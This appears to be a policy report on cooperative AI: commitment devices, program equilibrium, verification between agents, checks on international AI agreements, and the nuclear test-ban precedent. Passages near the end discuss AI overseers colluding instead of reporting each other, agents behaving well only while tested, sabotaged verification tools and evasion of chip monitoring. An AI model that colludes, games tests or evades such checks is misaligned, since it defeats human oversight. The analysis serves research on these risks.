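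Commitments are more dangerous in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two greedy players in the Prisoner's Dilemma only fall back to the 1 each they would have got anyway, but two drivers in Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels crash. Kokotajlo's main example involves two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is the split that maximises the product of the two gains. The other AGI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

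Standards for a fair split can differ widely. Suppose A and B divide 10, and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.7 and B 3.3, since each then has two-thirds of its maximum. If each agent has bound itself to insist on the standard that favours it, together they demand 11.7, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

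*The Commitment Races problem* answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has its own incentive to commit early, when it knows less. Threats and destructive fights may be fairly rare among people today, but people can't rewrite their own motives, whereas an AI system might bind itself permanently by changing its code. Kokotajlo makes this strong claim tentatively and supports it with hypothetical examples rather than observed cases. Nobody gains by threatening an agent that is known never to give in, which is a difficulty for the argument. But never giving in is itself an early commitment, and two agents with this policy can still disagree about what counts as a threat.

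Letting agents see proposed commitments before any of them takes effect can prevent incompatible commitments, but not if an agent can bind itself before the proposals begin. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds a stage to commitment games in which agents announce planned actions, and uses reinforcement learning to train them to decide which plans to bind themselves to. This promoted cooperation in several test dilemmas.

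### Programs that read each other

The fair rule, under which each player cooperates only if the other does, doesn't determine the outcome, since both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz solved this problem by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

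*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically and differs only in the name of one variable.

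DupocBot, from a 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues, avoids this weakness. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though the reasoning seems circular, since each copy has to prove that the other finds a proof. The result rests on a version of Löb's theorem, which implies that a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S. Here S is "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot", and DupocBot's code guarantees the conditional because the program cooperates when it finds a proof of S.

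Neither program rules out mutual defection, because two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only their own program. The method also commits a player to a program's code without controlling the information the program receives. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) gives the example of two cars that read each other's software at an intersection and rely on a shared signal to decide which goes first. An owner who could make their car misread the signal in its own favour would gain an advantage without changing its published program.

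### Good and bad equilibria

In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two-player games. With suitable conditional commitments, the players can reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Commitments can therefore support the payoffs of mutual cooperation (3 and 3), but also those of mutual defection (1 and 1) and extortion (4.3 for the extortionist and 1 for the other player).

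For anyone choosing what to develop, this result is mixed because it shows that the inability to commit is the only obstacle to cooperation in such games, but not which equilibrium the players will reach. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for several devices, including contracts and repeated play. Any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game can become an equilibrium once they have the device. Universal defection, with everyone rejecting every contract, can also be an equilibrium.

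### Safe Pareto improvements

An arrangement is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Agents often disagree about which improvement to choose, and that disagreement can cause a conflict. In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which agents can adopt without first agreeing on who should win. The agents change the game to replace each possible outcome with one that is better for everyone, so nobody has to predict which outcome would have occurred.

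*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives an example in which two parties to a dispute over a seaway play a substitute "token game". Every payoff *v* in the relevant part of the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2 in the token game. The table applies this formula to made-up payoffs for two countries that can each insist on control or yield.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
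| Both insist | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |
| A insists, B yields | 4, 0 | 4.4, 2 |
| A yields, B insists | 0, 4 | 2, 4.4 |
| Both yield | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

For instance, the countries might declare their moves on paper and accept a prearranged settlement instead of sending warships. If both insist, the settlement might be to close the seaway for a year. The formula keeps each country's ranking of the outcomes the same and shrinks the differences between their payoffs proportionally, so a country that would have insisted in the original game has the same reasons to insist in this one. If both countries play as they would have before, both are better off whatever the outcome.

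The method's safety depends on that last assumption. A leader who thinks a paper dispute is harmless might insist more often, and if both countries insist, they still get −4 each. The method also doesn't change the distribution of power. If A would have bullied B in the original game, A will bully B in the token game, though B will suffer less.

The players must also be able to bind themselves to the substitute. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, they hand the game to representatives with altered goals. According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, this is harder to arrange than commitments an outsider can check afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that can renegotiate. Each program first works out what it would have done, and if the combined result is wasteful, they move to an outcome that is better for both players.

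Safe Pareto improvements are harder to misuse than most commitment devices because they require both sides to take part, and they reduce the damage from a failed threat instead of making threats more credible. Outsiders could still be harmed, for example if a less destructive way to settle disputes over other people's territory makes such disputes more common.

### Ways to make a commitment binding

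A commitment can change the incentives to keep one's word, as a penalty does, or remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading army burns its boats so that it can't retreat. Dafoe and colleagues point out that unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, since an agent often only has to take a step it can't reverse. Conditional commitments are more powerful but need something that can observe what others do and respond.

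Reputation helps make promises credible, because an agent that breaks its word loses the trust that would have brought it future deals. It can also make threats credible, as when a gang always carries them out. AI agents may find reputation harder to use than people do. Wyse and colleagues note that a developer can start or shut down an agent at any time, so it may not last long enough to acquire a stable reputation. Agents can also commit themselves by delegating the decision to a trusted third party.

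A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out agreed terms, for example by holding both parties' deposits and paying them out when a condition is met. It works without a court, but it can act only on what it holds and on the information it receives. Trusted hardware resists tampering, so it can keep running a particular program even if its owner would prefer otherwise. It can also make communication more credible, for example by recording what a self-driving car's sensors detected before an accident.

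All of these devices work for threats as well as promises. A smart contract could release a payment when a supplier delivers, or destroy a valuable asset when a rival refuses a demand. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. A government might therefore give up the power to call off its threats so that others take them seriously.

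### Reading code and signing contracts

Program equilibrium was mainly theoretical until language models could write and interpret code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models can now read such programs fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. That is an error rate of 12% to 16% on programs that nobody wrote to be misleading.

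The researchers then had Kimi K2, an open model, write programs and revise them over ten rounds after seeing its opponent's previous code. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to use it where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful types spread, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, roughly as the folk theorem predicts. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the payoff-maximising agents took over. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading each other's code and more on past behaviour, so the experiment tests reciprocity at least as much as commitment.

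Contracts have produced larger effects. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, a contract is a set of payments between players that depend on what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, the players might agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3. The defector would then keep 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator would receive 3 instead of 0, so each player would do best by cooperating, whatever the other did.

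The researchers tested six language models in four social dilemmas. In the version with contracts, each model proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to accept the winning contract. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without any mechanism to support cooperation. They averaged 0.59 in repeated play with the same partner. With reputation they averaged only 0.32, and 0.23 when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. When the researchers simulated a population shifting towards the more successful models, the average with contracts rose to almost 1.

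Whether a contract helps also depends on its form. In Wyse and colleagues' game, two models cross a board by paying with coloured chips, and on some boards neither can finish without chips from the other. Both models finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time when software enforced the agreed terms. When a judge model interpreted an agreement written in ordinary language, both finished only 46% of the time. The players had promised each other about as much help under both kinds of contract, but with the ordinary-language contracts they more often refused the extra trades they still needed, usually on the grounds that the contract was enough.

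### Does consent protect the weaker party?

Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that multilateral commitments favour cooperation more than unilateral ones relies on each party's freedom to refuse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that freedom guarantees B only the payoff of 1 it would get by refusing, which may be far from a fair share. A can offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract with the same terms as the extortion. B should accept any contract that leaves it with slightly more than 1, so A again gets almost 4.3.

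Whether commitments need B's agreement matters more when A can do harm beyond defecting. Suppose A can bind itself to inflict 1 unit of damage on B whenever B defects. Defecting then leaves B with 0, so A can raise *q* almost to 1 and take nearly 5, while B gets almost nothing. If commitments needed B's agreement, B could refuse this one and keep its payoff of 1. Requiring agreement doesn't protect B if A can first damage B and then offer a contract to undo the damage, as ransomware gangs do.

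On some boards in Wyse and colleagues' experiments, one player, Red, could finish alone, while the other, Blue, needed Red's help. Contracts about who would pay for which moves raised Blue's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. This may be more because Red bargained poorly than because the need for its consent protected it. To work out a favourable contract about moves, a player has to plan a new route, and the models often accepted an equal exchange instead.

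The results were much less equal when the contract concerned points, which are easier to bargain over. On 39% of the boards, only one player received any points from the other. Red gained an average of 7.4 points when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers. Better negotiators might learn to drive equally hard bargains over moves. The experiment paired each model with a copy of itself, so it doesn't show what happens when one side has the stronger model.

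Tewolde and colleagues did pair different models. The table shows their average results on the scale from 0 to 1. A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, usually because others paid it.

| Model | No device | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (no reasoning) | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
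| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 |

Every model, even the weakest, did better with contracts, but some gained more than others. The figures for Claude and Qwen are particularly uncertain. The researchers thought Claude was sometimes too generous, so a principal can lose out when its agent is too accommodating, not only when its agent is less capable. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

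Outsiders have no such protection, because nobody asks for their consent. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Each system would gain by reporting the other, and the people who rely on the checks want it to do so. They varied how much each program could learn about its opponent and found that greater transparency allowed more cooperation, which in this setting means less reporting. A commitment device that helps honest traders trust each other could therefore also help dishonest overseers collude.

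### Which commitments to promote

The case for promoting every kind of commitment is stronger than the extortion example suggests. Suppose a fraction *f* of players have committed to the fair rule, the rest can't commit, and fair players cooperate with each other. A fair player always gets 3. A player with the greedy rule at *q* = 0.6 gets 4.2 from players who can't commit but only 1 from fair ones, an average of 4.2 − 3.2*f*. The greedy rule therefore does worse than the fair rule once *f* is above 37.5%, so wide access to fair commitments could protect people from extortion. But this works only if fair rules spread before greedy ones and if agents share an idea of what is fair, an assumption that fails in a commitment race.

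Promoting only multilateral commitments has some theoretical support. As Tewolde and colleagues note, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that letting players bind themselves unilaterally to make payments doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later researchers therefore turned to payments made in small steps, or to contracts that all players must accept. But unilateral and multilateral commitments are hard to keep separate. Separate conditional promises can add up to a contract, and a contract between two firms to punish a supplier is a unilateral threat from the supplier's point of view. A stricter rule would require the consent of everyone whose behaviour the terms reward or punish. That would rule out the threat against the supplier, but not a secret agreement between two overseers.

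A third position is to promote no commitment devices until researchers understand commitment races. This would avoid speeding up a technology whose worst effects may be irreversible. But it would also delay contracts, which produced some of the largest gains in cooperation in these experiments. Companies already supply smart contracts and payment systems for agents, so a charity's restraint there would change little. Restraint would matter more for devices that few others are building, such as ways for an AI system to bind its own future conduct without anyone else's agreement.

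The evidence favours the multilateral position with the stricter rule about consent, together with work on safe Pareto improvements. Kokotajlo asks for much more thought about how to prevent disastrous commitments before developers build AGIs that can modify themselves. Funders can support that work without supporting commitment devices themselves, for example by paying researchers to study how agents with different standards of fairness could avoid binding themselves to incompatible demands.

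## Verification and transparency between AI agents

Political scientists see two obstacles to cooperation between rational parties, and commitment devices address only one of them. The other is private information, which means facts that only one side knows, such as its military strength or the lowest price it would accept. Verification lets a party prove such facts instead of just asserting them.

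### How private information causes conflict

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 10 from the fighting. B has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A knows only that there is a 30% chance that B is strong. A makes one whole-number offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

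A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it accepts 61 but not 11. A weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10, so it accepts 11. If A offers 11, it keeps 89 when B is weak and expects 30 − 10 = 20 from the war that follows when B is strong. Its average is 68.3. Offering 61 would avoid war but leave A with only 39. A therefore offers 11 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

B can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong. If A believed the announcement, a weak B would make it too and get 61 instead of 11. So A has to ignore the claim even when it is true. If A's strength were also hidden, A would have the same reason to exaggerate. A proof of strength changes the result, because a weak B can't produce one. The table gives A's payoff first.

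| B's strength | Without proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (70%) | 89, 11 | 89, 11 |
| Strong (30%) | 20, 60 (war) | 39, 61 |
| Average total | 94 | 100 |

The political scientist James Fearon set out this explanation of war in 1995. Machines that negotiate can run into the same problem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites an experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning to bargain under incomplete information more often failed to reach agreement with people than did a model that imitated human negotiators.

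### What agents can prove to each other

Agents could use at least five kinds of evidence, each of which requires the other side to trust something.

| Tool | What it proves | To whom | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to code or weights | How the disclosed program works, as far as a reader can tell | Whoever receives access | That the agent actually runs this program |
| Cryptographic proof | One stated fact about some data | Anyone who checks the proof | The cryptography, and the source of the data |
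| Secure hardware | Which program a chip is running | Anyone who can check the chip's signature | The chip's supplier and its resistance to tampering |
| Tamper-resistant log | That nobody has changed past entries | Anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of the log | That the entries were true and complete when written |
| Agent identity | That a message came from the holder of a certain key | Anyone with the matching public key | Whoever linked the key to a person or firm |

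**Code and weights.** An inspector can read another agent's program, or run a copy to see how it responds to different offers. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, calls this white-box access. Black-box access shows only the agent's outputs for given inputs. But an agent could hand over a peaceful program and run an aggressive one. Full access can also reveal too much, since a seller's program may contain the lowest price the seller would accept.

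**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover first publishes a fingerprint of its data, which hides the data but would no longer match if the data changed. It then computes a proof that the fingerprinted data meet a stated condition, and the other side runs a check that will almost certainly fail if the data don't meet it. A patient could use this to prove one fact about a health record without handing over the record. But a proof that a file lists 1,000 tanks is no evidence that the tanks exist, so someone trustworthy has to vouch for the file. ARIA considers this kind of cryptography impractical for many applications so far, but recommends it for high-stakes uses where the computation is light or the users can tolerate the overhead.

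**Secure hardware.** Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. The chip also uses a private key, which its owner can't read, to sign statements about what it is running. With Confidential Computing, two parties can also send encrypted data to a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program without exposing the data and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. ARIA describes secure hardware as practical today but weaker than cryptography, and recommends it for low-stakes dealings or as one protection among several.

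In a tamper-resistant log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. A customer who kept yesterday's last fingerprint can detect the change. The customer can't use the log to detect an event that nobody recorded, though a secure chip that records its own activity would leave fewer opportunities for omissions.

**Identity.** Agents usually identify themselves with digital signatures, like those on A2A's agent cards. But a developer can give a badly behaved agent a new key, so a signature supports a reputation only if new identities are hard to obtain or tied to a known person.

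Some promises would need several of these tools. ARIA hopes for "verifiable forgetting", in which a lender reads an applicant's financial history and then proves that it has deleted the data. Secure hardware could show that a program erased its own copy, but it couldn't rule out that the lender had made another, so the data would have to stay encrypted outside the chip from the start.

### Disclosing only to those who cooperate

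Two sides may still go to war even when one can perfectly prove its strength to the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a dispute in which inspectors who measure B's strength would also discover B's weak point, which A believes is equally likely to be in either of two places. If A makes a sneak attack on the right place, A gains 15 and B loses 25, say, but if A attacks the wrong place, A loses 20. Without inspectors, A would expect to lose 2.5 from a sneak attack, so it doesn't make one. With inspectors, A would know where to attack. A strong B that admits them would get 61 without the sneak attack but only 36 with it, which is less than the 60 it expects from war. B therefore turns the inspectors away, and the two sides fight.

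DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that follows two rules:

- Reveal private information to another player only if that player's device is the agreed one.
- Take the agreed action if every device is the agreed one, and otherwise punish whoever deviated.

In the example, B would admit inspectors only if A's device bound A to offer 61 and leave the weak point alone. A would then get 39 from a strong B instead of 20, and B would get 61 instead of 60.

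They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. The others may share their private information to punish a deviator, but they must keep it from the deviator, who could otherwise use it to limit the damage. An earlier theorem, published by Françoise Forges in 2013, covered commitment without verified disclosure and allowed only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about their private information. Verified disclosure removes this restriction by making such lies impossible. This matters because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that in some bargaining situations no efficient outcome satisfies the restriction.

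Like CliqueBot, these devices cooperate only with the exact devices they expect, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that judges other programs by their decisions. With a small probability *ε*, it discloses and cooperates without checking further. Otherwise it simulates the other programs and cooperates if they do. The small probability stops the programs from simulating one another forever but makes them slightly exploitable. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most *u*[(1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1] by deviating, which is about 2% of *u* when *ε* is 1%.

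The theorem requires that nobody can disclose false information, that players can bind themselves to rules that depend on one another's devices, and that they share a trustworthy source of randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system is transparent enough or able to make such commitments. They suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the devices' outputs, meaning the actions to take and the information to disclose. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had withheld. But both sides would have to trust the box, which brings back the weaknesses of secure hardware. Separately trained neural networks might also be unable to recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated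 in advance. The theorem also covers many outcomes, so agents could still disagree about which one to program into their devices.

### Checking agreements about AI development

Verification between the organisations that build AI may be useful sooner. Suppose two governments agree to limit AI development, and their payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. A government that cheats gets 5 if nobody notices, but only 1 if the other side notices and immediately abandons the agreement too. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating yields an average of 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. Complying yields 3, so cheating is no better than complying once *d* reaches one half.

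Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking such an agreement into four parts. Inspectors need to confirm that:

- the declared training and use of AI happened as described;
- the declared models, data and code follow the rules;
- known data centres did no large-scale work in secret;
- nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest. If three of these checks have a 90% chance of catching a violation and the fourth has a 40% chance, *d* is in effect 40%, and cheating yields 3.4. Adding a second, independent check with the same 40% chance to the weakest part raises *d* there to 64%, so cheating yields only about 2.4. Baker and colleagues propose up to six such layers, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

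| Layer | How it detects violations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and secured chips check the declared work | Technical problems remain, and checking probably needs separate trusted computers |
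| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | They depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence themselves | Third parties can't easily check it |

Extra layers help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Two devices from the same compromised factory, for example, might miss the same violation. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect determined states to be able to evade the first three layers until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements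 About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term because physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for missing technology, though governments would have to let inspectors in.

The RAND proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller violations could escape notice. As chips and algorithms improve, the same dangerous system will need fewer resources. Because verification can't prevent violations indefinitely, Baker and colleagues see it as a way to oversee the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences. Writing good rules is a separate problem, since a model could score below the permitted limit on a test and still be dangerous.

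Verification can also concentrate power. Some chip features could both detect violations and switch off the offending chips, which would give whoever controlled those features great influence over other countries' AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Research between rivals

Rival governments might worry that joint research on verification would help the other side build better AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined this concern in a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether cooperating on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure or evaluations would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They judged verification and protocols less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure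 and evaluations.

Their main reason is that verification usually confirms a claim someone has already made, whereas evaluations are meant to find new facts about a system. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model probably won't help anyone train a better one. Joint development can also make both sides more willing to trust the result.

Bucknall and colleagues based this judgement about risks on reasoning rather than measurement, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. They warn that designing checks for AI chips could require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware, and that inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself. A participant could also secretly build a weakness into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make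 such sabotage harder to hide.

### The case on the three criteria

Verification appears to help honest agents more than deceivers because only true claims can pass a sound check, whereas persuasive skill can help both. Dafoe and colleagues' list of promising capabilities accordingly includes hardware that can verify observations.

Verification also seems harder to misuse than skill in modelling other minds. A hostile agent can't use a sound proof system to prove a falsehood, and an agent can decline to prove anything it doesn't want to reveal. Proving a single fact is safer than giving full access to code because an attacker has less to study.

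Neglect is a weaker reason to prioritize some tools than others. ARIA observes that demand from the AI and cryptocurrency industries is already improving secure hardware, and Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Huawei and Google among the companies that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. This technology is most commonly used to protect customers' data from their cloud provider. Companies have less reason to build secure hardware for rivals who trust neither each other nor the chip's supplier.

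ARIA is trying to fill part of this gap. It argues that interactions among many agents get too little attention compared with the behaviour of single agents. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) puts the budget of ARIA's programme at £49.8 million. Part of the money will pay for an Arena, due to open in early 2027, in which agents try to complete tasks without breaking their users' security rules while hostile teams attack the agents. A charity entering the field now would therefore have to find work that ARIA won't fund, such as some of the hardware needed for international agreements.

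### When proof does harm

Verification favours honesty over deception, but it can also help agents coerce others. Secure hardware, like other commitment devices, can make threats credible. For example, a criminal could use it to prove that a program will publish a company's stolen files unless the company pays.

Pressure to disclose can come from the market even if nobody makes a threat. In the earlier car sale, a buyer who couldn't tell the sellers' limits apart offered everyone 91 when most would accept no less than 90. Now suppose sellers can prove their limits, and the buyer assumes that anyone who doesn't has the lower limit of 60 and offers them 61. Sellers with the higher limit must prove it to get 91, and the others get 61 whether or not they disclose. As a group, the sellers lose as much as they did when the buyer could infer their limits.

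The sellers would avoid this loss in another equilibrium, where the buyer treats silence as uninformative and keeps offering 91. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reports a similar result for a broader class of games, in which a player who can disclose hard evidence is worse off in some equilibria than one who can't. The right to refuse disclosure therefore doesn't fully protect its holder when others can draw conclusions from a refusal. A trading platform could protect sellers by banning proofs of price limits.

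Verification can also help cartels enforce their agreements. Two bidders who agree to keep an auction price low each have a reason to secretly outbid the other, which protects the seller. If they can verify each other's bidding programs, that reason disappears. Cryptographic proofs could let them check compliance without showing a regulator what they had agreed. Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency between programs made collusion easier, and ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may help misaligned agents or malicious people collude against others. Funders could reduce this risk by favouring tools that also let affected outsiders or a regulator check the agreement, though colluders would have no reason to choose those tools.

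Even if an agent honestly discloses its code, others may not be able to tell how it will behave. Language models misjudged some of the short programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests. A neural network is much harder to interpret, because its behaviour depends on huge numbers of weights instead of readable rules. Current methods for mathematically proving properties of language models are severely underdeveloped, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Testing a copy of the agent can also mislead, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends and then stop. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program guards against this by hiding how many layers of simulation surround each copy, but a real negotiation may contain many other clues that it is not a test.

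Verification is therefore more dependable for simple facts or strict limits than for a model's future choices. For example, a developer can place a model inside a small conventional program that blocks every payment above £100. Another company could inspect that program, and secure hardware could confirm that it was running. Neither company would need to predict what the model would try to buy.

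## Arms control verification as a precedent

In 1959 the United States began a large research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, partly because it was unwilling to sign a ban on nuclear tests without a way to detect violations. It also wanted to learn about Soviet weapons, but the programme is close to what advocates of differential technological development recommend.

### The test-ban talks and Project Vela

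The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban on 31 October 1958. According to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, American policy was to sign only if an effective control system policed the ban. Underground tests were the main difficulty. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive particles over long distances, but an underground one may leave no trace outside except a tremor that resembles an earthquake. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958, only a few dozen institutions worldwide practised seismology, the study of such tremors, and only one underground nuclear test had taken place.

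Detecting explosions was easier than telling them apart from earthquakes. Suppose a network records 1,000 earthquakes a year that are as strong as a small nuclear test, and mistakes 2% of them for explosions. If a country carries out one secret test, it is one alarm among 21, and the other 20 are false. Checking all 21 sites would require a lot of access, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes Soviet objections to on-site inspections as an obstacle for much of the Cold War. Reducing the error rate to 0.2% would leave only three sites to check.

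With so little data, politics influenced the science. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data.

In 1959 the Berkner panel, a group of American experts, reported on how to improve the detection of nuclear tests. The Defense Department responded on 2 September by giving its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) money to start a research programme, soon called Vela. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the programme aimed to lower the detection threshold (the smallest explosion the instruments could reliably pick up), find dependable ways to identify explosions, and develop techniques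 for on-site inspection, including ways to locate explosions more accurately.

The United States spent $202 million on seismology under the programme before 1970, much of it on building and running networks of instruments. ARPA's yearly budget for seismic research and instruments fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $16 million by 1987. Those 18 yearly budgets total about $262 million. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency also oversaw the development of a worldwide network of standard seismographs and paid for research in other countries.

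### Four treaties

| Treaty | What it limits | Main means of checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each country's own sensors, including satellites | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban (1974) | Caps underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons | Seismic sensors, with further procedures agreed by 1990 | In force since 1990 |
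| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions (1976) | Caps explosions for purposes such as mining | Seismic sensors, exchange of data, some inspections | In force since 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | Bans all nuclear explosions | International network of sensors | Not in force |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal. ARPA developed sensors to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, but the first pair of Vela satellites were launched only after the governments had signed the treaty, so it can't have depended on satellites already in orbit.

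The threshold treaty posed a different technical problem because monitors had to estimate the size of an explosion, not just detect it. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the United States and the Soviet Union had observed this treaty and the one on peaceful explosions since 1977, although neither was ratified. The two governments renegotiated the verification arrangements from 1982 to 1990. They agreed on new procedures, and attitudes towards Soviet compliance changed, but van der Vink and Paine found that people had misused technical arguments for political ends. American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping the two sides make progress.

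President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, and 141 countries, including the other four recognised nuclear powers, signed over the next five months. Its monitoring network is designed to have about 300 stations that pick up tremors, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which reviews this system and others, notes that the network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Verification under the treaty cost about $100 million in 2020.

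### What detection made possible and what politics decided

Partly because of Vela, governments could sign a ban on underground tests by 1996 with good reason to expect that they would notice violations, which they could not have done in 1958. But the National Research Council also observes that each new treaty led researchers to pursue more demanding goals, so some of the spending resulted from agreements rather than helping to bring them about.

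Better detection also did not determine whether governments would agree. The two unratified treaties worked for years before the superpowers had settled how to verify them. The comprehensive treaty's monitoring network already operates, but several countries named in the treaty still have to ratify it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical questions about enforcement matter only once both sides are open to a deal. Nobody can say whether better seismology in 1963 would have led to a full ban.

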